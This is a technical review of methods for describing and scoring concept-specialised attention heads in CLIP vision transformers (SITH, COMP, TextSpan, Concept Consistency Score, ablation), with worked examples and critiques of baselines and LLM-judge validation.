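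The simplest way to describe a direction is to list the k texts most similar to it (top-k). But if the direction stands for "a red apple", the list may contain only texts about red things or only texts about apples. Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP) instead builds the direction from several texts, with no negative weights. Basile and colleagues linked TextSpan to the same family of algorithms. NNOMP covers more of the direction than top-k, but the texts it picks may have little to do with one another.

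Gentile and colleagues designed Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP) as a compromise. It works as follows:

1. Score every text in the pool that is not yet on the list, and add the one with the highest score.
2. Recompute the weights of all chosen texts so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the direction, without using negative weights.
3. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the remainder.
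4. Repeat until the list has K texts.

With r for the remainder and S for the set of texts already chosen, the score of a text γ is

$$\text{score}(\gamma) = r^\top \gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma' \in S}\gamma^\top\gamma'$$

The first term rewards texts that explain what the chosen texts leave unexplained. The second rewards texts similar to those already chosen, and it is zero in the first round. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two. With λ = 0, COMP is the same as NNOMP.

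Suppose a direction has coordinates (0.96, 0.28, 0) and the pool holds four texts. "Red" is the most similar to the direction, so all three methods select it first, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.28, 0). The table shows the second round.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the direction | Similarity to the remainder | Similarity to "red" | COMP score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reddish" | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.92 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
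| "red telephone" | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| "telephone" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

Top-k adds "reddish", NNOMP adds "telephone" and COMP adds "red telephone". The cosine similarity between the direction and its reconstruction is 0.96 for "red" and "reddish", 0.97 for "red" and "red telephone", and 1.00 for "red" and "telephone". COMP would instead add "telephone" with λ at 0.2, and "reddish" with λ above about 0.63. Gentile and colleagues tested λ values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and used 0.3 for their published examples.

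### The directions inside a head

Gentile and colleagues applied SITH to the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, which contain 64 heads and 4,096 writing directions. They drew descriptions from ConceptNet, a public database of words and phrases. They list the five strongest pairs of directions for six of the heads, each with up to five texts.

In L23.H8, all ten directions are about colour. The writing directions are red, purple, blue, orange, and a mixture of yellow and blue. L23.H11 has a similar set for letters, including M, P, S and D. COMP describes each direction separately, so its coherence term can't make the descriptions of different directions match. A theme shared by all five pairs is therefore good evidence that the head is specialised. It also supports the idea that a property such as colour can span several directions, which a test based only on a head's main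 direction would miss.

Several results agree with the TextSpan catalogue for the same kind of model. L22.H2 has directions for house rooms, shops and outdoor places, and TextSpan also describes it by types of setting. The strongest writing direction of L22.H7 is about winter, and its TextSpan list names seasons. A direction in L21.H11 combines beaches with places in southern California, which fits that head's geographic role. TextSpan describes L20.H4 by numbers of people, but the head's strongest direction under SITH includes "two credit cards" as well as "two girls" and "comedy duos", so at least this part of the head seems to respond to pairs in general.

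Both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, so they could share its errors. But they use different evidence about the head, and their agreement makes it unlikely that these roles are artefacts of ImageNet.

Other heads are less specialized. The directions of L22.H3 cover trousers, curtains, tables, dresses, feet and mugs. Gentile and colleagues group these under "objects/body parts", a label so broad that it would fit a large share of all photographs.

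The reading and writing directions in a pair usually both fit the head's theme, but they often correspond to different or opposite concepts within it. L23.H8 reads yellow and writes blue, and L23.H4, a head for people, reads women and writes men. Reversing both signs would not remove this contrast. Gentile and colleagues treat such pairs as a sign of a shared theme but do not explain why a head would turn one concept into another. The final map may describe poorly what the head reads, since it fits the output of the last layer better than the input to a head.

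### Fidelity and coherence

A good description should match the direction, and its texts should make sense together. Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from texts. They measured coherence by having the language model GPT-5-mini rate each list from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one clear meaning). They compared lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 texts.

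Top-k produced coherent lists with low fidelity, and lengthening the lists barely raised it. NNOMP reached high fidelity, but its lists were less coherent even with five texts. COMP came close to NNOMP on fidelity and produced more coherent lists. This pattern held in all four layers and for the reading directions in the last layer.

COMP's advantage over NNOMP in coherence is partly built in, because COMP favors texts that resemble one another and the judge then rates whether the texts belong together. COMP measures resemblance with CLIP's text encoder, while the judge is GPT-5-mini, so the two measures are not identical, but texts that share a word will tend to score well on both. For example, one of the lists for L23.H8 contains "yellow press", "yellow clothes" and "yellow fever", although only "yellow clothes" necessarily describes something that looks yellow.

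NNOMP has no such bonus, so its coherence ratings are cleaner evidence about the model. Running COMP on random directions with the same pool would be a useful control. If the resulting lists also got high ratings, the ratings would reflect COMP and the pool more than the attention heads.

None of the methods reconstructs the directions completely. In the plots, fidelity stays at about 0.7 or below, even with 50 texts. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, the reconstruction accounts for about half of the direction's squared length. Gentile and colleagues suggest the rest may include noise and information that doesn't correspond to any concept.

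Part of the shortfall in fidelity may come from how it is measured. The texts have 768 dimensions, but the original directions have 1,024, and mapping a reconstruction back cannot restore whatever the final map discards. That missing part has no direct effect on the image vector, so fidelity may understate how well the texts describe what a head contributes.

Both fidelity and coherence improve towards the last layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest that this may be because earlier layers encode simpler visual features for which ConceptNet has few good terms, or because the final map suits those layers' directions less well. If the map is the cause, earlier heads could have a clear role and still score low. This matters when comparing models, since a method could find fewer aligned heads in one model simply because the final map fits its earlier layers badly.

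### Accuracy with reconstructed directions

To check whether the descriptions preserve the important information, Gentile and colleagues replaced the original writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions. Zero-shot accuracy barely fell on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. They also plotted the accuracy with every head in that layer set to zero, to show how much the model relies on the layer.

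This supports the reconstructions as a set, but it doesn't show that each label is right. The test also changes only one layer of the model. A complete description of one head takes many texts, up to 320 with five per direction.

Gentile and colleagues tested the labels more directly with an editing experiment. For each of three datasets, they strengthened directions whose labels resembled concepts related to the class names and weakened the others. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random rescaling lowered accuracy slightly on all three. The gains are small, but they suggest that the labels contain some information about which directions are useful. They also removed directions related to backgrounds, which improved the classification of birds in misleading surroundings.

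### Agreement with retrieved images

Gentile and colleagues also checked whether the texts fit images. For each direction, they searched CC12M for the images whose class token at that layer was most similar to the direction. GPT-5-mini then rated how well four of these images matched the texts, from 0 to 2. SITH's descriptions matched their images well, particularly in the last layer. TextSpan did worse, both with its original pool and with ConceptNet.

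The comparison favours SITH because each of its lists describes only one direction, while a TextSpan list summarises a whole head, which has up to 64. TextSpan's lower score therefore doesn't mean its label for the head is wrong.

The rating scale is also generous. Two fitting images out of four are enough for the top score, and the judge is instructed to be imaginative and accept symbolic connections. The class token also contains the output of all earlier components as well as the head's, so an image can match a direction even if the head wrote very little in that direction. The test is better evidence for what a direction means within the model than for what the head does with a particular image.

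### The choice of description pool

SITH's results depend on the pool of texts, as TextSpan's do. Gentile and colleagues compared four pools:

| Pool | Entries | Content |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 3,498 | Image descriptions from ChatGPT |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | Frequent words and two-word phrases from LAION-400M |
| WordNet | 153,000 | An English dictionary database |
| ConceptNet | 1.35 million | Words and phrases in many languages |

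ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity with top-k, NNOMP and COMP at every list length. Gentile and colleagues attribute this to ConceptNet's size and finer distinctions. The SpLiCE pool leaves out texts that are very similar to others, so it may not distinguish "cherry red" from "scarlet red". The TextSpan and SpLiCE pools also exclude unsafe content, so neither can be used to correctly label directions for nudity or violence.

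The extra entries would bring some improvement even if they were meaningless. The highest cosine similarity between a given direction and N random vectors in d dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N / d}$. With d = 768, this is 0.15 for 3,498 vectors and 0.19 for 1.35 million. These numbers are only a guide, because the embeddings of real texts are not randomly distributed. Testing a pool of random vectors as large as ConceptNet would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

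A bigger pool can also make coherent lists easier to find because it contains more near-synonyms. Researchers who use SITH to compare models should therefore keep the pool and λ the same.

### Heads after further training

Researchers usually cannot match heads between two models by number, but they can if one model started as a copy of the other. Gentile and colleagues matched heads this way to study fine-tuning. They trained the value and output matrices in the last four layers of the ViT-L/14 for ten passes over datasets of flowers, pets or birds. They paired the old and new writing directions and computed a similarity between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to directions with large singular values.

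The directions stayed very similar after fine-tuning, and Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly adjusts an existing set of features. They also applied COMP to the difference between the old and new matrices, and GPT-5-mini rated most of these directions as relevant to the new data. However, in the flower test, a direction counted as relevant if even one of its texts concerned flowers or nature in general.

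This is evidence that brief training on narrow data leaves established heads largely intact. It doesn't show how the original data shaped them, since every run started with heads already trained on LAION-2B.

### The same roles in other models

In their supplement, Gentile and colleagues also apply SITH to three other models: Apple's MobileCLIP-L/14 and the ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. They publish eight heads from these models, compared with six from the original ViT-L/14.

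| Role | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-H/14 | MobileCLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | L23.H8 | L11.H2 | L31.H13 | – |
| Locations | L22.H2 | – | L31.H12 | L22.H10 |
| People | L23.H4 | – | L31.H7 | – |
| Letters | L23.H11 | – | L31.H11 | – |
| Materials | L23.H0 | – | – | L23.H13 |
| Numbers | – | – | – | L22.H0 |
| Objects and body parts | L22.H3 | – | – | – |

A dash means only that the supplement lists no such head. Gentile and colleagues matched heads by theme, which they inferred from the texts for the five strongest pairs of directions. They did not calculate a matching score or publish a count of all the specialised heads in each model. The examples cover one of the 144 heads in ViT-B/32 and four of the 512 in ViT-H/14.

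Gentile and colleagues conclude from these results that specialised heads are a fundamental property of such models, whatever their design, scale or training. On their project page, they call specialisation "a universal property of CLIP-trained models". The examples support the weaker claim that heads with similar themes can occur in models of different sizes. These heads are less alike than the supplement suggests when it calls their operations "identical". The colour head in the ViT-B/32 mostly covers black, white, grey, gold and brown, whereas the one in the ViT-L/14 covers brighter hues.

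The case for independence from architecture rests on MobileCLIP, which Gentile and colleagues describe as building on FastViT, a hybrid design for fast image processing. But *MobileCLIP* (2023), the paper they cite for it, presents four models, S0, S1, S2 and B. Apple released the L/14 separately, as *MobileCLIP-L-14*. Its name and the layer numbers in the table are consistent with an ordinary ViT-L/14. If it is one, the comparison involves no change of architecture.

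MobileCLIP's training also depends partly on other models and their data. Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) explain in *MobileCLIP2* that the original family was trained on DataComp-1B with added synthetic captions, which were written by a model trained on LAION-2B. The MobileCLIP models also learned to imitate two existing ViT-L/14 CLIP models, one from OpenAI and one trained on DataComp data. If Apple trained its L/14 in the same way, similar head roles could partly reflect this imitation. The imitation applies to similarities between whole image and text vectors, so it doesn't copy heads directly, but it encourages the new model to make the same distinctions.

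Gentile and colleagues link their findings to the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar data converge on similar features. Models trained on broad collections of web images can share head roles even if data has a strong effect, because a collection with little writing or few colour words might produce different heads. The supplement doesn't list the training sets of the ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14, and the comparison doesn't vary the size or diversity of the data while holding other things constant.

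Two models can have heads for the same roles but different numbers of heads for each role. If one model had a single head each for colours, letters and locations, and another had six of each, both would fill the same three rows of the table. A larger dataset could produce such a difference without adding new roles.

SITH could supply the missing count if researchers applied it to every head with a fixed rule. One option is to find the set T of directions that share a theme and calculate

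$$\frac{\sum_{j \in T}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j^2}$$

A theme's share of a head's value-output matrix is the sum of the squared singular values for the directions that match the theme, divided by the sum for all directions. If all 64 singular values were equal, five matching directions would make up about 8% of the total, but if those five had much larger singular values than the rest, they could make up most of it. A head would count as specialised if the theme's share exceeded a chosen threshold, which would have to be the same for every model.

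## How the concept alignment of heads is scored

Counting concept-tracking heads requires turning the texts that TextSpan and SITH produce into numbers. Two studies led by Avinash Madasu of Intel Labs do this for the same six models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. Both take TextSpan's first five texts for every head in the last four layers, 320 heads in total. ChatGPT then gives each list a label such as "Colors" or "Locations", after seeing five lists that the researchers labelled by hand. The studies differ in who then decides whether the texts fit the label.

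### The association and entanglement scores

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, judged the fit by hand. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three texts that match the label. Let $C_h$ be the label of head h and $T_1$ to $T_5$ its texts, and let $m(T_i, C_h)$ be 1 if a text matches and 0 if it doesn't. For H heads, the score is

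$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5} m(T_i, C_h) \ge 3\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The entanglement score measures how often heads share a label:

$$E = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[C_{h'} = C_h \text{ for some other head } h'\right]$$

The entanglement score, E, is zero if every head has its own label. Madasu and colleagues define both scores only in words, and their definition of entanglement could also mean $(H - L)/H$, where L is the number of distinct labels. If five heads have the labels colours, colours, colours, letters and animals, E is 0.6 by the first formula and 0.4 by the second. The published values are all whole numbers of heads divided by 48 or 64, which fits both formulas.

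Low entanglement makes it easier to trace a property to a single head, but it does not measure concept alignment. A model with four heads that respond purely to colour gets a worse entanglement score than one with a single colour head and three heads whose labels are unique but meaningless.

Entanglement also depends on the wording of the labels and the number of heads. The labels published in 2025 include both "Location" and "Locations" for the same model, and an exact comparison would treat them as different. If a labeller picked each head's label uniformly at random from 50 options, the expected value of E would be $1 - (49/50)^{H-1}$. That is 0.61 for the 48 late heads of a Base model and 0.72 for the 64 late heads of a Large model, so comparing the two sizes fairly requires correcting for the number of heads.

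### The Concept Consistency Score

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu and colleagues replaced the hand judgements with those of three language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet. A text counts only if all three accept it. With $m_j$ for the verdict of judge j, the Concept Consistency Score (CCS) of a head is

$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} m_1(T_i, C_h)\, m_2(T_i, C_h)\, m_3(T_i, C_h)$$

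It ranges from 0 to 5. CCS@K is the share of heads with a score of exactly K:

$$\text{CCS@}K = \frac{\text{number of heads that score } K}{H}$$

If the labels and judgements were the same, the association score would equal CCS@3 + CCS@4 + CCS@5.

Madasu and colleagues describe H as the total number of heads in the model, but their fractions are again multiples of 1/48 or 1/64, so they cover only the last four layers. If 16 heads in a Large model score 5, its CCS@5 is 0.25, although those heads are only 4% of the model's 384 heads.

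In the study, a score of 5 counts as high, 3 as moderate, and 0 or 1 as low. Scores of 2 and 4 have no category. Based on the published fractions, 79 of the 320 heads are high, 75 moderate and 36 low, which leaves 130 with a score of 2 or 4.

A score of 5 requires 15 acceptances, three for each text. If each judge accepted a fitting text 95% of the time and the judges erred independently, a perfectly consistent head would score 5 only 46% of the time ($0.95^{15}$). Real judges probably make many of the same mistakes, which would raise this figure, but the top score is still hard to reach when the label is specific.

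### Three heads scored

Madasu and colleagues publish the texts for several heads. The table shows shortened texts for three of these heads. The study reports totals and categories but not which individual texts match, so the division into matches and mismatches is based on what the texts contain.

| Head and model | Label | Texts that match | Texts that don't | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L23.H5, ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | Nature | Tree branches, flowing water, a meadow, a smoky plume, spring blooms | None | 5 |
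| L11.H11, ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | Letters | The letters J, K and C | A swirling eddy, an awe-inspiring sky | 3 |
| L21.H6, ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | Professions | An animal trainer | Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, a leg | 0 or 1 |

If these three were all the heads in a model, the association score would be 0.67, the entanglement score 0 and CCS@5 0.33.

The score depends on both the label and the texts. "Professions" fits at most one of the texts for L21.H6, but "Human activity" would fit four. A low score can therefore mean that the texts have little in common or that ChatGPT chose a poor label.

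Some other published examples conflict with the study's appendix. For instance, L22.H10 appears as an animal head, with texts about a grouse, a donkey and a penguin, but the appendix lists L22.H10 of the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 as a colour head. The TextSpan catalogue by Gandelsman and colleagues also gives colours for that head.

### How well the judges agree with a person

To check the judges, Madasu and colleagues selected 100 TextSpan descriptions from three of the models. One of the authors decided whether each description fitted its label, and the study compared these decisions with those of the language models. It reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

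$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two sides agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each accepted texts at random at its own rate. Kappa was 0.821 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 0.813 for the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 and 0.827 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

Across all six models, the published scores imply that the judges accepted about two thirds of the texts. If the author accepted the same share, the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$) is 0.56, and a kappa of 0.82 means agreement on 92% of texts. This is good agreement for single texts, but CCS combines five. If disagreements are independent, the author and the judges would agree on all five texts for only 66% of heads ($0.92^5$), and a head misses the top score if even one text is rejected.

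The sample is also small. If the 100 texts are divided evenly among the three models, each kappa is based on about 33 texts and has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. Rating by an author of the study is a weaker check than rating by an outsider who doesn't know what result the researchers expect.

For yes-or-no ratings, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are equal when both allow for ties, and kappa cannot exceed them. But for the ViT-B/32, the study reports a Spearman correlation of 0.737, a Kendall correlation of 0.781 and a kappa of 0.821. Either the three statistics come from different ratings, or at least one is wrong.

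The extra judges may have contributed little. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), used GPT-4o alone and checked it on 50 descriptions, with kappas from 0.676 to 0.758. The later version added two judges, but its CCS@K values are the same as the earlier ones for all six models.

Each new judge can only veto texts, so adding judges can lower a head's score but never raise it. If the texts and labels stayed the same, identical distributions therefore mean that no head's score changed, and that Gemini and Claude accepted all of the roughly 1,067 texts that GPT-4o had accepted. If each text had even a 1% chance of being vetoed, independently of the others, the chance of no vetoes would be about 1 in 45,000. The table more likely still contains only GPT-4o's verdicts.

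### What the check leaves out

A CCS value depends on three steps. TextSpan selects texts to describe a head's output, ChatGPT labels the texts, and the judges compare the texts with the label. The human check covers only the third step. If TextSpan returned five place names for a set of random vectors, ChatGPT would label them "Locations", the judges would accept all five, and the author would agree. Kappa would be high even though the vectors did not come from a head.

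For the same models and the same threshold of three matching texts, 118 of the 320 heads pass in the 2024 study and 237 pass by CCS. The number of passing heads rises from 7 to 30 in one model but only from 29 to 42 in another.

If language models and a human judge agree on about 92% of texts, replacing the human with the models would not explain such a large change. The labels probably differ between the studies, or the 2024 judges applied a stricter standard. Either way, the number of aligned heads depends heavily on decisions that the human check does not test.

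### Labels that fit almost any text

Of the 79 heads with the top score, 13 are labeled "Descriptive", "Descriptions" or "Visual". Every text in the pool describes something visual, so these labels don't identify what a head tracks. Four of the 13 top-scoring heads in the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 have such a label, compared with none of the 11 in the DataComp-trained ViT-B/32.

The catalogue by Gandelsman and colleagues gives examples of such lists for the same kind of ViT-L/14. Its texts may differ slightly from those used for the CCS values. For L21.H6, four of the five texts are the same in both sources.

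| Head | What the five texts name | Label in the CCS study | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21.H5 | An inquisitive face, typographic patterns, a big object, a reflective landscape, a burst of motion | Descriptive | 5 |
| L22.H5 | A harmonious colour scheme, cheeks, vitality, captivating scenes, dramatic light and shade | Visual | 5 |
| L23.H9 | A cathedral, a reptile, a seagull, a clover, space exploration | Descriptive | 5 |
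| L23.H1 | A retro diner, an athlete, a bioreactor, retro gaming, an antique artefact | Diverse | 0 or 1 |

When a list has no theme, its score can depend on which label ChatGPT gave it. The lists for L23.H9 and L23.H1 are about equally incoherent, but their scores are at opposite ends of the scale. ChatGPT labeled one list "Descriptive", which is true of any text, and the other "Diverse", which cannot be true of a single text. Of the 36 heads with low scores, 17 are labeled "Diverse", "Diversity", "Varied" or "Variety".

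A head with a vague label can also have a specific theme. L20.H4 of the same model scores 5 as "Subjects", although "Number of people" would better describe its texts in the catalogue. Another 17 top-scoring heads are labelled "Subjects" or "Objects", and finding out which of them have a narrower role requires reading their texts.

Fixed labels would prevent some of this. *DeAR* (2026), which adapts CLIP-like models to new tasks, also starts from TextSpan but sorts each head's texts into the same five attributes: colour, shape, texture, object and location. If $P(c)$ is the share of a head's texts that belong to attribute c, the entropy of these shares is

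$$-\sum_{c} P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

The entropy is 0 if all the texts belong to one attribute and 0.97 if three are about colour and two about shape. *DeAR* treats heads with low entropy as specialised and heads with high entropy as generalists. It selects its five attributes from 12 groups of concepts, one of which is text. The five include neither "descriptive" nor "letters", so the method has no category for tracking letters, one of the clearest roles in the catalogue.

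### Testing a label on the texts that produced it

ChatGPT chooses each head's label from the same five texts that the judges then use to test it, which makes a match more likely by chance. Suppose a pool has five themes of equal size, and a head's five texts are drawn from it at random. The chance that at least three are about a given theme, such as colour, is 5.8%. If the labeller can pick whichever theme is most common, the chance that at least three texts match the label is five times as high, or 29%.

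Under the same assumptions, all five texts would share a theme by chance, giving a score of 5, only 0.16% of the time. If a label fits 90% of the pool, that rises to 59%. CCS@5 is therefore far less prone to chance matches than the association score, provided the labels are narrow. These figures are only a guide, because the texts in a TextSpan list depend on one another and are not random draws.

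One remedy is to choose the label from some texts and test it on others. Gandelsman and colleagues let TextSpan return up to 60 texts per head, so a labeller could see the first five and the judges could rate the next five. However, later texts describe smaller parts of the head's output, and they might not fit its theme even if the head is specialised. Labelling from the odd-numbered texts and testing on the even-numbered ones would be fairer.

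### Heads that the pool describes badly

A head can score 5 only if the pool contains five texts that fit its role and TextSpan selects them. L23.H11 of the LAION-trained ViT-L/14 shows how a specialised head can miss the top score. Its strongest directions under SITH all concern letters, but the TextSpan catalogue lists just two texts about letters for it (N and J), followed by texts about a chance discovery, a fin and an unusual angle. The head is absent from the published lists of high, moderate and low scores, so its CCS must be 2 or 4.

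This result may occur because TextSpan discourages near-synonyms. A head that responds to writing in general may use up its letter texts quickly, while a head with separate directions for many letters can fill all five places. A lack of suitable texts can't explain the result, because the pool contains plenty of letters. CCS might therefore favour concepts that vary in several ways over concepts that vary in only one.

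### Baselines

Madasu and colleagues report no score for random directions or untrained networks in either study, so it is unclear how many heads would score 5 by chance. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the texts in the pool with random vectors, but they measured classification accuracy, which does not show how consistent the lists would look.

Two controls would help. The first applies the same random rotation to all of a trained head's outputs before running TextSpan, which preserves how much the outputs vary and how they relate to one another but destroys their relation to the texts. The second runs the whole procedure on an untrained image encoder. Its outputs still depend on the pixels, so a few of its heads could really track brightness or colour.

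If a share b of control heads scores 5, one could report the excess over chance in the same way as kappa:

$$\frac{\text{CCS@5} - b}{1 - b}$$

If CCS@5 is 0.25 and the baseline b is 0.10, the corrected value is 0.17. The baseline would have to come from the same architecture, text encoder and pool as the model it corrects, because each of these could affect how often a theme appears by chance.

Some scores for other purposes already have a baseline of this kind. *FaCT* (2025), a method for explaining image classifiers, measures how consistent a concept is across images by comparing the relevant image regions using a separate vision model, DINOv2. It then subtracts the consistency of a random concept with a random map of regions, so a score of zero means no better than chance, which is not true of CCS.

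Studies of models that generate text from images often use random heads as a control. *Head Pursuit* (2025) compares the 16 or 32 heads it selects with random sets that match them in the number of heads per layer. Without this matching, a method could appear to work only because it picks heads from influential layers.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) also uses random sets of heads matched by layer. On one of its two measures, three of the four random sets scored between −0.10 and −0.14, so zero would have been the wrong reference point. The selected heads did better than the random ones, but they often differed between selection methods. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 20 heads under two published scores had only 2 in common.

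### Tests on images with known content

A stronger test would choose the concept in advance and use images in which its presence is known. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this for written words in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They inserted text into images at known positions and measured which heads responded to the patches that contained it.

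They first trained a sparse dictionary, which splits each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given feature, let $a_t$ be the attention weight on token t and $g_t$ the amount of the feature in what the head reads from that token. The token's attribution is

$$r_t = a_t\left(g_t - \sum_s a_s g_s\right)$$

This is positive if the token contains more of the feature than the attention-weighted average, which means that extra attention to it would strengthen the feature. Liu and colleagues set negative values to zero and average the rest separately over the patches with text, $R_{\text{text}}$, and the other patches, $R_{\text{other}}$. Their normalised Text Attribution Score is

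$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{other}}}$$

Averages of 0.03 and 0.01 would give a score of 0.75. A head's score is the mean over its features. A head counts as a text-reading head if its score is extreme for its layer, and heads with scores in the middle get no role. CCS, by contrast, always starts by labeling a head.

This test needs neither a description pool nor a judge, and nobody can adjust the concept to suit the result. Its main limitation is that it covers one concept, chosen because words are easy to insert. Inserted words also add sharp edges, so a control with meaningless shapes of the same size would help show whether a head responds to writing or just to contrast.

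Liu and colleagues also used CLIP's image vectors to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Features for written words tend to score low because the images may share nothing except the text. A test that required a head's top images to look alike would therefore miss heads that respond to written text.

For colour, place or number, researchers could use photographs that people have already labelled. Let $\bar{c}_k$ be a head's average output for images with label k, and $n_k$ the number of such images. The share of the head's variance that the labels explain is

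$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \bar{c}_k - \bar{c} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert c_i - \bar{c} \rVert^2}$$

A colour head should have a high value for colour labels and low values for labels of other properties, as long as the properties vary independently in the image set. Shuffling the labels gives an exact baseline, with an expected value of $(G-1)/(N-1)$ for N images and G different labels, or 0.009 for ten colours and 1,000 images. Unlike CCS, this measure would also show how much of a head's output is unrelated to the concept.

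Gandelsman and colleagues used labelled images in a less direct test. They chose location heads by reading their texts, then removed them from models that had to classify birds against misleading backgrounds. This improved classification more than removing random heads did, so the chosen heads carried information about the background.

### Predicting a head's response

A label that describes a head should let someone predict how the head responds to images that weren't used to choose the label. Liu and colleagues relied on such a prediction in one version of their defence against misleading text in images. They recorded the average size and spread of each text-reading head's output on images without text. They then suppressed the head only when its output was unusually large, which they took as a sign of text in the image. The defence still worked, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary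 images, which suggests that these heads respond more strongly when text is present.

A direct version would give a person or a language model only the label and a set of new images, and ask them to rank the images by how strongly they expect the head to respond. The score would be the correlation between this ranking and the head's actual responses. Vague labels would lose their advantage, because "descriptive" gives no basis for a prediction, while "letters" gives a clear one.

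Human raters could also judge the lists of texts without knowing where they came from. They would see lists from all the models being compared, mixed in random order with control lists from untrained networks and rotated outputs. Several raters would judge each list, and each would name a theme or answer that there is none. Agreement between raters would measure how clear the themes are, and how often they found themes in the control lists would measure how readily people see patterns in unrelated texts.

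## What happens when heads are removed

A label that correctly predicts how a head responds doesn't show whether the model relies on that head. The task may not need the head's information, or other heads may supply it too. Researchers test reliance by ablation, in which they replace a head's output with something uninformative and measure the resulting loss in performance.

### Zero and mean ablation

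Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many images. To see why the choice matters, let c be a head's direct contribution for one image and $t_k$ the text vector of class k. The head adds their dot product to the score of class k, and this splits into two parts:

$$c^\top t_k = \bar{c}^\top t_k + (c-\bar{c})^\top t_k$$

A head's output is the sum of its average over all images and a part that depends on what the head detects in the current image. Mean ablation removes only the second part. Zero ablation removes both, so it can lower accuracy even if the head detects nothing. Suppose a head adds 0.04 to the score for "cat" and 0.01 to the score for "dog" in every image. Mean ablation leaves both scores unchanged, but zero ablation lowers "cat" by 0.03 relative to "dog", so the model will now call a cat a dog wherever "cat"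 led by less than 0.03.

The timing of the replacement also matters. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced a head's term in the final sum, which doesn't affect the later layers because they have already used the original output. Disabling a head while the model runs also changes what the later layers receive, and they may pass the damage on or make up for it.

Removing heads one at a time can miss information that several of them share. Suppose the right class leads by 0.05, with heads A and B contributing 0.03 each and everything else contributing −0.01. Removing either head alone leaves the right class ahead by 0.02, so neither head would seem to matter, but removing both puts it behind by 0.01.

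### Removing heads by their consistency score

Madasu and colleagues removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero. For each of their six models, they removed every head with a CCS of 5, meaning all five of its descriptions fit its label. In a separate run, they removed every head with a CCS of 0 or 1. The two runs differed greatly for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, fell from 78.10% to 63.93% without the high-scoring heads and to 76.44% without the low-scoring ones. They conclude that CCS reliably identifies the heads a model depends on.

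The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for all six models. The numbers in brackets show how many of the heads are in the last layer, counted from the study's lists.

| Model | Heads scoring 5 | Heads scoring 0 or 1 | Accuracy, intact | Without heads scoring 5 | Without heads scoring 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 (4) | 4 (2) | 75.68 | 71.31 | 73.61 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 (4) | 8 (3) | 72.07 | 70.50 | 70.43 |
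| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 (6) | 4 (1) | 78.10 | 63.93 | 76.44 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 13 (6) | 6 (0) | 82.82 | 78.91 | 75.38 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 (3) | 11 (1) | 86.94 | 86.29 | 85.97 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 21 (5) | 3 (1) | 88.29 | 86.48 | 88.19 |

In three of the six models, removing the low-scoring heads hurt performance more than removing the high-scoring ones. The clearest case is the LAION-trained ViT-B/16, which lost 3.9 points without its 13 high-scoring heads and 7.4 points without six low-scoring ones. On Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, removing the same six heads lowered this model's score by 16 points. Their labels include "Variety", "Diverse", "Textures" and "Traits", so heads without a consistent theme can still be important.

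CIFAR-10 is the least favourable dataset for the study's conclusion. Across seven classification datasets and six models, accuracy was lower without the high-scoring heads in 37 of 42 comparisons. On Food-101, removing the high-scoring heads reduced the LAION-trained ViT-B/16's accuracy from 86.63% to 67.54%, while removing the low-scoring heads reduced it to 81.4%.

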